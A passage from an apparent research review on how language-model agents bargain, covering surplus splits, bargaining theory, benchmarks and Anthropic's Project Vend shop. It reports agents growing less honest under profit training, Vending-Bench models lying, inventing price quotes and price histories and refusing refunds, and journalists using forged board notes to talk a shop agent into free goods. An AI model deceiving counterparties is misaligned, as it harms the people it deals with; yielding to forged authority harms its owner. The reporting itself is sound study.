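In these negotiations, the uninformed agent usually got the better price. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers earned 58 to 70 percent of the available surplus, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew both, sellers earned 62 to 68 percent. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the surplus.

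The opening offers suggest why. The typical uninformed agent knew only a range for the other side's limit, and opened about a fifth of the way into it from the end that suited the agent best. For example, a rice buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 would open at about $1.38. If the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, this bid is too low four times out of five.

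Across the five models, 66 percent of uninformed buyers and 71 percent of uninformed sellers opened with a price that the other side could not accept without a loss. When both agents knew both limits, 5 to 7 percent did. Uninformed agents made larger concessions but still ended with a better price, because their opening prices were so extreme.

The table applies the average offers to a good for which the seller's limit is $5 and the buyer's is $6.

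| | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's first bid | $5.12 | $4.71 |
| Buyer's last bid | $5.48 | $5.36 |
| Seller's first ask | $5.88 | $5.82 |
| Seller's last ask | $5.45 | $5.32 |
| Midpoint of the last offers | about $5.47 | $5.34 |

The uninformed buyer's first bid is 29 cents below the seller's limit. The seller knows this bid is unrealistic but still opens slightly lower than usual and then concedes more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the buyer's ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position, and that the seller settles because it knows a profitable deal exists.

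An extreme opening also carried little risk in this experiment. Agents had six rounds, and delay didn't hurt them unless they reached the end without a deal. The buyer's limit was never below the seller's, so a deal was always possible. In a market where many pairs have nothing to gain from trading, or where the other side can leave for a competitor, the same opening could end the negotiation. The effect also didn't appear with the untrained Qwen3-8B.

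Erdogan and colleagues found that agents did gain from knowing the other side's limit when they could make the only offer. When the exchange was limited to two messages and the seller moved first, sellers on all ten models earned more when they alone knew both limits than under coarse disclosure. When the buyer moved first, sellers with the same knowledge earned the same or less on nine of the ten models. In the sealed auctions, giving exact limits to only one side raised that side's share with all four models tested. An agent therefore seems to profit from knowing the other's limit when it can name a price that the other side cannot counter, and to profit much less when the two can keep haggling.

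### Training for profit reduces honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded buyers and sellers in training only for their share of the surplus, but the agents also became less honest. Honesty scores started at about 2 and fell by roughly 0.35 points for buyers who knew both limits. For sellers who knew both, they fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the training algorithm.

The effect on trust was less consistent. Trained sellers became 0.26 to 0.65 points less credulous. Trained buyers became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. Untrained buyers also became 0.46 points more credulous when they faced one of the two trained sellers.

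When the researchers trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself, each side learned to press for a larger share of the surplus instead of splitting it evenly. Prices generally shifted toward the seller, and the agents closed fewer deals, which lost them up to 14 percent of the available surplus.

Some of the fall in honesty scores may reflect tougher prices rather than false statements. In one negotiation over a bag of salt, the trained seller wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties while asking $7.00, though it could have accepted as little as $4.52. The buyer agreed to pay $6.50, above its limit of $6.17. The judge gave the seller a 0, the score for an outright lie, although neither agent mentioned a limit in the published first-round messages. The judge may have reacted to something in the second round or treated the high price itself as dishonest.

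### Talking a shopkeeper into a discount

People can also talk agents into ignoring their own interests. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

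Claudius also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes had cost. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 percent staff discount, it agreed and announced it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

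Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item and could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts this required research among the most effective changes.

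A second agent, in the role of chief executive, was less useful. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

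Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both setups. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how nearly 70 journalists twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its supervisor's authority. The second trick must have worked on the newer setup, since the forged notes concerned the supervisor. The shop also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and it finished more than $1,000 in the red.

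Later models seem harder to fool, although the evidence comes from simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that scammers could not get money out of Claude Opus 5, which earned more than any model Andon Labs had previously tested. But Opus 5 also lied, invented price quotes and refused to pay refunds. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had earned less after Anthropic removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Andon Labs believes this training had also contributed to dishonest dealing.

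Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories to support its demands, yet it earned $9,235 on average, compared with $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Earnings depend on many decisions besides haggling, so they don't show whether the fake histories lowered the prices Opus paid.

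None of these shops had a version in which customers could send only numbers, so we can't tell how much of the lost money was due to free text. But the tricks in the newsroom needed words, since a customer can't forge board notes in a numerical bid. Numbers can still mislead agents, since the first quote can shift prices throughout an order-book session.

Software in a chat market can also enforce an agent's limit, whatever the agent agrees to in conversation, as Erdogan and colleagues had it do in their bargaining experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it didn't know the other side's exact limit, and the software blocked all 13 attempts. In 11 of them, the agent recommended rejecting the offer in its explanation. The reply format required the decision before the explanation, so the agent may have accepted before working out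 whether it would lose money.

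## Do language-model negotiators bargain rationally?

An agent can stay within its price limit and still bargain badly. In a chat published in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), a seller with a cost of $1,000 rejected a bid of $1,050 and asked for $1,200. The buyer, who could pay up to $1,100, ended the conversation. Without a deal, they lost a joint surplus of $100.

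Rational bargaining takes at least four skills: refusing deals that lose money, completing deals that would benefit both sides, working out the other side's price limit, and responding to incentives such as the cost of delay. This seller refused to sell at a loss but failed to complete a deal that would have benefited both sides, probably because it overestimated what the buyer could pay. Current models are good at refusing deals that lose money and much worse at learning about the other side.

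### What theory predicts

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational bargainers would divide a known surplus if gains are worth less to them the later they arrive. The bargainers take turns proposing a split until one accepts. Each has a discount factor, δ, which is the fraction of a gain's value that remains after a one-round delay. With a δ of 0.9, a gain of $100 in the next round is worth $90 now.

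Suppose both have a δ of 0.9 and there is $100 to divide. Let x be the amount that whoever is proposing can expect to keep. If the second bargainer refuses the first offer, it becomes the proposer and can expect x one round later, which is worth 0.9x today. The first proposer therefore offers 0.9x, and the second accepts:

x = 100 − 0.9x, so x = 100 / 1.9 = 52.63

If the first proposer has a discount factor of δ₁ and the second has δ₂, the first gets this share:

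(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

A player's share falls as it becomes less patient. When both players' discount factors, δ₁ and δ₂, are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 percent. Its share rises to 94 percent if δ₂ falls to 0.4, and drops to 16 percent if δ₁ falls to 0.4 instead. In every case the second player accepts the first offer, because both players can foresee the result and waiting only shrinks the amount they divide.

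Bargaining is harder when buyers and sellers keep their price limits private. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. The result assumes that traders are self-interested and free to walk away, and that no outsider subsidises them. Each trader can get a better price by misstating their limit, but this sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade.

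The ceiling of 84 percent of the possible surplus mentioned earlier comes from an example by Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in which the buyer's value, v, and the seller's cost, c, can be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both submit a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the best equilibrium, traders who have a chance of a deal submit these prices:

bid = 2v/3 + 8.33

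ask = 2c/3 + 25

A buyer who values the good at 60 bids 48.33. A seller with a cost of 30 asks 45, so those two trade. A seller with a cost of 45 asks 55 and misses a deal with a surplus of 15. With these formulas, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. Only 56 percent of the profitable pairs meet that condition, but they are the pairs with the most to gain, so traders still capture most of the surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other trading rules do better in this setting.

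### Strong models rarely accept a losing deal

Bad deals are fairly hard to recognise in the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer orders goods that cost the seller $30 a unit and resells them for $60 each. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. Both agents have instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit.

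The three flagship models never accepted one. The three mid-tier models accepted one in 0.6 percent of negotiations, and the three older models in 19.2 percent. Among the older models, the rate was 36.2 percent for GPT-4o mini, 20.0 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one of these three that reasons at length before answering. That may be why it did better, but it is also newer than the other two.

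Most of the errors look like faulty arithmetic. In 109 of 138 cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Suppose a high-demand buyer orders 80 units. It sells them all only when demand is strong, so it sells about 76 on average and expects about $4,560 in revenue. A buyer that multiplies 80 units by $60 each gets $4,800. It might then agree to pay $4,700, expecting to gain $100, and lose about $140 on average. The seller's calculation is easier because it only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit.

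Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents a simpler check, comparing one price with one limit, and required them to calculate their gain before acting. They ran a tournament in which each of five models bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. For 200 of the products, the buyer's limit was below the seller's.

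Agents accepted a loss in less than 1 percent of cases where a good deal was possible. Where none was possible, buyers accepted a loss at most 0.4 percent of the time, but GPT-4.1 sellers did so 2.3 percent of the time. These rates depended largely on the opponent. When no good deal was possible and OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent, while o3 never did when selling to itself. An agent that rarely accepts a loss against mild opponents may therefore still do so against a forceful one.

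Older models also needed firmer instructions. In early trials by Deng and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Ultra sometimes treated its minimum price as a target, so they repeated in the prompt that the limit was absolute. The agents still struck a deal in about 5 percent of the cases where no deal could benefit both sides, sometimes because the price was close to the limit.

Newer models seem to almost never accept unprofitable deals, at least when they know their limit exactly. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model faced 600 negotiations in which no profitable deal existed. Twelve models made no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

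### Completing a deal is only part of the job

Agents also complete most of the deals they should. The supply-chain agents fell 4.6 percentage points short of the full surplus. Contracts with the wrong quantity or other poor terms accounted for 2.9 points, failed negotiations for 1.1, and deals that lost one side money for 0.6. Those losing deals reduce the total so little because the payment only moves money between the two sides. A contract can have the ideal quantity and still cause the buyer a large loss, so capturing most of the surplus is no evidence that agents protect their owners.

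Deng and colleagues found high efficiency as early as 2024. They paired each of ten buyer limits with each of ten seller limits, all from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran ten conversations per pair. The agents traded 91.8 percent of the time when the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and realised 92.7 percent of the possible surplus overall.

The paper compares this with a theoretical ceiling of about 74 percent, but that figure applies to an especially unfavourable distribution of limits. The 84 percent ceiling above assumes limits spread evenly over a continuous range, which is closer to this experiment. The agents exceeded that ceiling too, but this doesn't make them more rational than the theory's bargainers, because the ceiling applies only to traders who bluff whenever they can profit from it. Agents that accept the first offer within their limit will complete more deals, but may gain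 less for their owners.

TERMS-Bench measures what an owner would get. Every model negotiates against the same program, which has a hidden limit. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple bargaining programs that give up a fixed fraction of the distance to their own limit with each offer.

| Negotiator | Deals, when both sides could gain | Share of surplus kept, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|
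| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Program that concedes 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| Program that concedes 1% | 92.2% | 27.3% |

The program that concedes 30 percent closed as many deals as any language model but kept little more than half as much surplus as Claude Opus 4.6. A high deal rate therefore requires no skill, at least against this opponent. GLM-5.1 missed more deals than GPT-5.5 but earned more overall because it got better prices. When price is the only term, the deal rate roughly indicates how much surplus two traders realise together, but not how they split it.

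*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people. In groups of three, 216 people traded coloured chips and received their gains from one randomly chosen game in cash. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other colour. Players took turns proposing swaps, with three proposals each, and could not send messages. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of programs they call Bayesian agents.

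A Bayesian agent starts with the range of values the other players might place on the chips and rules some out as it watches them play. For example, if a player refuses six blue chips for six green ones, the agent concludes that this player values blue at $0.50 or less. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account the chance that someone accepts.

In the game with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent. Across all versions of the game, Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent and Gemini agents 42 to 45 percent. No group could expect to reach the maximum, because it is calculated as if someone who knew every value allocated the chips.

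People and GPT-4o got similar totals but bargained differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have cost them money. Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

For example, suppose the proposer values a blue chip at $0.20 and its partner values one at $0.90:

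| Proposal | Proposer's gain | Partner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blue for 6 green, an even swap | $1.80 | $2.40 | $4.20 |
| 6 blue for 3 green, a generous offer | $0.30 | $3.90 | $4.20 |
| 6 blue for 10 green, a demanding offer | $3.80 | $0.40 | $4.20 |

The players' combined gain depends only on how many blue chips change hands, because both players value green chips equally. A group of GPT-4o agents loses nothing by being generous as long as each agent gives and receives about equally often. The owner of a generous agent could lose a lot if the other players were Bayesian agents, but Qian and colleagues never had the two kinds of agent play each other, so the size of that loss is unknown.

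GPT-4o's agents also often traded away chips that they needed later. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine of its ten red chips. On the next turn, another player offered it a swap worth $2.00 to it, but the swap required ten red chips. A player that looks ahead would weigh this risk before accepting the first trade. Both language models in the study date from 2024. Newer ones might plan better, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini could not reliably propose valid trades in this game.

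### Agents learn little about the other side's limit

In private-information bargaining, one side can also use an offer to learn about the other. If a seller offers terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept and the buyer refuses, the seller can infer that demand is probably low.

In the benchmark for the supply-chain experiment, when the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the negotiation in the second round. Language-model sellers instead opened with an average order of 60.5 units, roughly midway between the quantities that suit the two kinds of buyer. By our calculation, a 60-unit contract would yield only about 83 percent of the possible surplus with a high-demand buyer and 62 percent with a low-demand one. The final contracts were much better than this, so the agents evidently corrected the quantity through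 counteroffers. This trial and error took longer than the benchmark negotiation.

o3, which won Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, had a more effective sequence of offers. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55 percent of its remaining margin per round. With a cost of $100, it would ask for about $304, then $192, $141 and $119. A buyer with a limit of $200 might accept the second ask, and one with a limit of $150 might accept the third. The seller can therefore charge more to the buyer who can pay more, without knowing either limit. Economists call this price discrimination.

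As a seller, o3 kept 77.0 percent of the surplus in its deals and reached a deal 95.6 percent of the time when one was possible. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than the other models, kept 47.2 percent of the surplus and reached a deal 98.0 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, giving up 67 percent of its remaining margin each round, and kept only 24.3 percent of the surplus. Despite these concessions, it also reached a deal least often, 86.4 percent of the time.

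The strategy relies on buyers accepting early. A buyer that expected the price to keep falling could wait and pay $119 instead of $192. Some opponents resisted better than others. As a seller, o3 kept 88.4 percent of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7 percent against itself.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) repeats Yale's statement that the study gives some of the clearest answers yet about which AI wins a negotiation and why. It is clear which of the five models wins, but the reason is less certain, because the 15,000 negotiations compare only five models and o3 differs from the others in more than its opening price. A direct test would require the same model to open at different prices.

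A seller can lower its price step by step without estimating the buyer's limit. TERMS-Bench checks for such estimates by asking each agent in every round what it believes about its opponent's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. The opponent is a program, and its offers are useful evidence because, apart from random noise, each one closes part of the gap between its last price and its limit. Suppose the opponent is a seller that asks $100, then $80, then $68. The second concession is 60 percent of the first. If every later concession is also 60 percent of the one before, all the concessions will total $50, so the seller's limit is about $50. The real program varies its pace, and agents don't know its rule, so they can't be this precise, but their estimates should still improve as offers accumulate.

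For every leading model, the overall error in its beliefs about the opponent stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. Most of the error came from misjudging the opponent's stance, which may matter less than misjudging its limit. Negotiations that last ten rounds may also be the hardest to read. But Grok 4.20, whose beliefs were the most accurate, kept only a middling share of the surplus, so better beliefs didn't reliably lead to better prices.

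Zhang and colleagues then gave agents the information they had failed to infer, starting with the correct probabilities for the opponent's limit and other traits, given the offers so far. This closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal program, and 18 percent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with the probabilities than without them.

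When the researchers revealed the exact traits, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 closed the rest of the gap, but almost all of GPT-4o mini's gap remained. The stronger models can therefore use a known limit against this opponent, but they do poorly with a range of possibilities, which is all that real negotiators usually have.

### Agents respond to the cost of delay, but too weakly

Deng and colleagues tested Rubinstein's model by telling each agent the other's limit and instructing the agents to be more or less patient. Patient sellers, who moved first, got about 63 percent of the surplus. When the researchers told both sides to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, the sellers' share rose to about 78 percent. In Rubinstein's formula, these shares correspond to discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28.

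The effect is in the right direction, since the first proposer should gain when both sides are in more of a hurry. The discount factors are weak evidence of rational bargaining, because the formula gives a discount factor for any seller's share between 50 and 100 percent. The agents may never have weighed the future. A buyer told to hurry might just accept an early offer, which would favor the seller, who makes the first one.

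*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides a stricter test because its instructions state both sides' discount factors as numbers. The agents were too slow to agree, taking 2.98 rounds on average, whereas rational bargainers would take 1.25. When gains are discounted for delay as the instructions specify, the agents realised 66.2 percent of the possible surplus, while rational bargainers would realise 96.4 percent.

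Stronger models had no advantage once scores were discounted for delay. The flagships scored 65.3 percent and the older models 65.4 percent, because the flagships wrote better contracts but took longer to agree on them. The discount lowered Qwen3-Max's score from 98.7 to 50.8 percent. GPT-5.2 needed about one round fewer, and its score fell from 98.2 to 76.9 percent. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move shortened its negotiations and raised its discounted score without changing how the two sides split the surplus.

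Agents finished slightly sooner when delay reduced the value of a deal more. They took an average of 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 rounds when the buyer's was 0.4. But at 0.4, a buyer's gain in the third round is worth only 16 percent of the same gain in the first, so 2.63 rounds is still far too long.

The split of the surplus also shifted toward the more patient side, but by less than Rubinstein's formula predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer got 40.2 percent of the surplus, compared with a prediction of about 13 percent. When the two factors were reversed, the buyer got 70.9 percent, compared with a prediction of about 91 percent. The buyer's share therefore rose by about 31 percentage points instead of 78. Going first made little difference. Buyers got 54.1 percent when they made the first offer and 52.8 percent when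 they didn't, while the formula implies an average gap of about 8 points for the discount factors used.

The four factors in the paper's calculation together explain only 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. The paper attributes 90 percent of that explained variation to patience, so patience matters far more than the other three factors but still leaves most of the differences between negotiations unexplained.

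An owner can also misstate its patience. A firm that loses 10 percent of its gain with each round of delay can give its agent a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the other side will also see 0.7. In theory, this should weaken the firm's position. As expected, all nine models did best on average as sellers with the true value of 0.9. But five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower number. With 0.7, GPT-4o mini gained 278 units of profit and GPT-5 mini gained 234, when the possible surplus averaged about 1,560.

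When delay really cost 30 percent per round, as sellers, seven of the nine models did best by claiming to be more patient than their owners were, as theory predicts. No single rule worked for buyers.

These gains are probably overstated. The researchers picked the best of three discount factors after seeing the results, and each average covers only 15 negotiations, so chance will have inflated some of the best results. Statistical tests do confirm that the stated patience affects profits. When the true discount factor was 0.9, choosing the best value for each situation would have gained buyers an average of about 75 units and sellers about 18, or roughly 5 percent and 1 percent of the average surplus.

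Whether the slowness matters in practice depends on the agent's owner. A round between two agents takes seconds, so a firm may lose nothing by letting them talk for longer. But the agents had an explicit formula for the cost of delay and didn't follow it closely.

### Strategy or imitation?

Language models learn from text in which people haggle, so an agent may open high and concede slowly only because people usually haggle that way. A copied habit and a calculated move can produce the same offers, so the offers alone can't show whether the agent is bargaining rationally. A more informative test is to change the incentives and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

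The agents' response to patience is partial evidence that they bargain strategically, and so is some of the bluffing in the supply-chain experiment. A high-demand buyer can get a lower price by pretending that demand is low. A language model that classified the agents' reasoning found this tactic in an average of 13.8 percent of high-demand buyers' turns and 1.3 percent of low-demand buyers' turns, so the agents with a reason to pretend did so more often. However, high-demand buyers pretended least when they were impatient, although under the benchmark that is when they should pretend most.

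In TERMS-Bench, agents adapted too little to their opponents. Each model had a recognisable style, such as opening high and holding firm or moving quickly to a compromise, and kept it against all six types of opponent. An agent isn't told which type it faces, and one style may work reasonably well against several types, but this consistency still seems to come more from habit than from adapting to the opponent.

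The models also reacted to their opponent's tone in ways that lowered their earnings. Zhang and colleagues compared how models did against opponents whose messages hinted at their real stance and against similar opponents whose messages gave little away. A rational agent could use the hints or ignore them, so they shouldn't lower its earnings. All 13 models kept 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the hints were present, and the effect was statistically clear for nine. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much, while pressure made them bargain less steadily.

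That resembles how people might react, but agents don't always bargain like people. In Qian and colleagues' game, people proposed even swaps, while the language models made generous offers that few of the people matched. The researchers suggest that training on cooperative conversations may explain this generosity. Tactics can also come from the prompt. Bergemann and colleagues advised every agent to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions, so none of their models had to discover these tactics. This shared advice doesn't explain why o3 opened so much higher than the other four models.

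Human negotiating advice can work between agents whether or not the agents understand it. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Principles from human negotiation theory mattered, and MIT Sloan reports that ruthless agents did not do best, although many contestants had expected them to. Warmth may be a good strategy in itself, or it may work because the opposing model has learned to respond to it as people do.

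Bergemann and colleagues separate the effects of imitation and reward more directly in a training experiment. They first trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to copy transcripts of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1.

Copying made the models much tougher negotiators. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8B model raised its share of the surplus from 22.4 to 40.8 percent. The improvement carried over to o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, and to both cheap and expensive goods, so it must have learned more than a list of prices. But the 14B model learned to hold out for too long as a seller, and its deal rate fell from 97.3 to 49.3 percent.

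Reinforcement learning reversed most of this. The 14B seller's deal rate rose to 99.0 percent, and its share of the surplus returned almost exactly to its starting level, about 40 percent. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning eroding the gains from imitation, but the change was profitable for this seller. Even if it had kept 70 percent of the surplus in completed deals after imitation, it would have earned only about 35 percent of the available surplus, because half its negotiations failed. After reinforcement learning, it earned about 40 percent.

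Reinforcement learning left the 8B buyer worse off. After learning by copying, the buyer closed about 70 percent of possible deals and so earned about 28 percent of the available surplus. Reinforcement learning then cut its share of the surplus from completed deals to 20.4 percent, so it would have earned less than before even if every negotiation had ended in a deal.

The reward helps explain why the models came to agree so readily. An agent scored points for its share of the surplus in a profitable deal but nothing for either walking away or accepting a loss, so it had no reason to prefer walking away to a losing deal. When no profitable deal existed, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 4.0 percent of negotiations before training, 0.5 percent after copying, and 4.0 percent after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5 percent. Bergemann and colleagues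 propose explicitly penalizing losing deals and training against a wider range of opponents.

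## Does a stronger model or a better instruction win a better price?

A buyer that accepts the best ask in an order book pays the same price whichever model represents it. If the ask is 6.50, Buyer 10 from the earlier example gains 3.50 whether its agent is skilled or clumsy. In a private thread between Buyer 10 and Seller 3, neither side loses at any price from 3 to 10, so the buyer can gain anything from nothing to 7, depending on who bargains for each side. Traders in an order book still need skill to time their trades, but rivals' quotes limit how much they can lose through a bad decision.

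In Project Deal, stronger models got better prices, while asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. But in the supply-chain experiment, changing the discount factors in the instructions moved a large part of the surplus from one side to the other.

### Language models against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested language models on cases from an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school, probably Yale, where four of the seven researchers work. They screened 326 models, chose 13, and ran more than 25,000 negotiations between them. Students finishing the course took part in another 167 sessions. Each side had private information, and the two sides exchanged free-text messages for up to six rounds.

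| Case | Subject | Negotiators | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street | Price of a property | Student sellers, GPT-5 buyer | 89 | GPT-5 kept 60.3% of the surplus |
| Top Talent | Seven terms of a job offer | Students in either role against GPT-5 | 55 | Students kept 53.8% of the surplus |
| SnyderMed | Several terms of a job offer | Students against students | 23 | Joint gain of 0.874 on a normalised scale |

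In the property case, GPT-5's advantage over the students was statistically significant. But students always played the seller, and no two students played this case against each other, so part of the advantage may come from the buyer's role. Measuring how much came from skill would require a round with the roles reversed.

In Top Talent, the students' small lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). They had just been coached in this kind of negotiation and did the exercise in their own time. Forty completed deals are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. The evidence that GPT-5 outperforms people is therefore stronger for bargaining over price alone than for negotiating a job offer with many terms.

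It also did well against other models, finishing clearly ahead in a separate case about price alone.

### What a weaker agent costs its owner

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of having a weaker agent than the other side's. The agents haggled over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Each of the nine models bought from and sold to every model, including itself.

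The researchers then treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak. They compared 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% higher |
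| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | about 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | about 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | about 7% lower |

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the largest seller loss as 14 percent of profit. The table in the original paper compares average payments, so the 14 percent is a loss of revenue, and the percentage loss of profit must be larger. Suppose an item retails for $1,000 and costs the seller $700. At a discount of 6.1 percent, the seller charges $939 and makes $239. If a weaker agent sells it for 14 percent less, the price is about $806 and the profit falls by more than half, to $106.

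The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the percentages in the last column. The average discounts, which don't have this problem, show the same pattern.

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. This is partly because bargaining started at the retail price, and even DeepSeek-R1 got only 6.1 percent off when it bought from a copy of itself. A buyer that paid full retail would have paid only about 6.5 percent more than that. But the seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's when there was plenty of room to bargain. The average discount differed by just 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, whereas changing the seller shifted it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

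These models differ in age and training as well as strength. Zhu, Sun and colleagues therefore tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers, both against one another and against DeepSeek-R1. This is better evidence that capability itself affects the price.

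The models that got the best price per deal didn't make the most money overall. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest at pushing prices in its favour, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4o mini had the highest profit margin per sale but lost too many sales. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and number of sales better, and its total profit was 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5.

### Tight budgets and generous ones

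Weak agents can also spend money their owners don't have. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent got a discount and agreed to pay $900.

In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B broke its price limits most often, with an over-budget rate of 11.8 percent as a buyer and a below-cost rate of 7.9 percent as a seller. The rates for GPT-3.5 were 6.3 and 5.8 percent. Stronger bargainers didn't always keep to their budgets better, since o3 exceeded its budget more often (2.7 percent) than GPT-4o mini (0.4 percent). Some violations may be measurement errors, because GPT-4o read each conversation to extract the price and decide whether the buyer had accepted.

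The researchers included budgets at or below the seller's cost, where walking away was often the right decision. No buyer went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price.

Generous budgets led some buyers to pay more than the retail price. When buyers could spend 20 percent more than retail, some revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to disclose it unless necessary. The seller then based its price on that budget. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and both Qwen models sometimes overpaid in this way, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not.

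Buyers also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across the five budgets, compared with 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Part of the variation across budgets arises because a buyer with a low budget can only accept a large discount. Still, an owner who enters their full bank balance as the budget may give the agent a reason to stop haggling early.

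### What entrants' prompts did in the MIT competition

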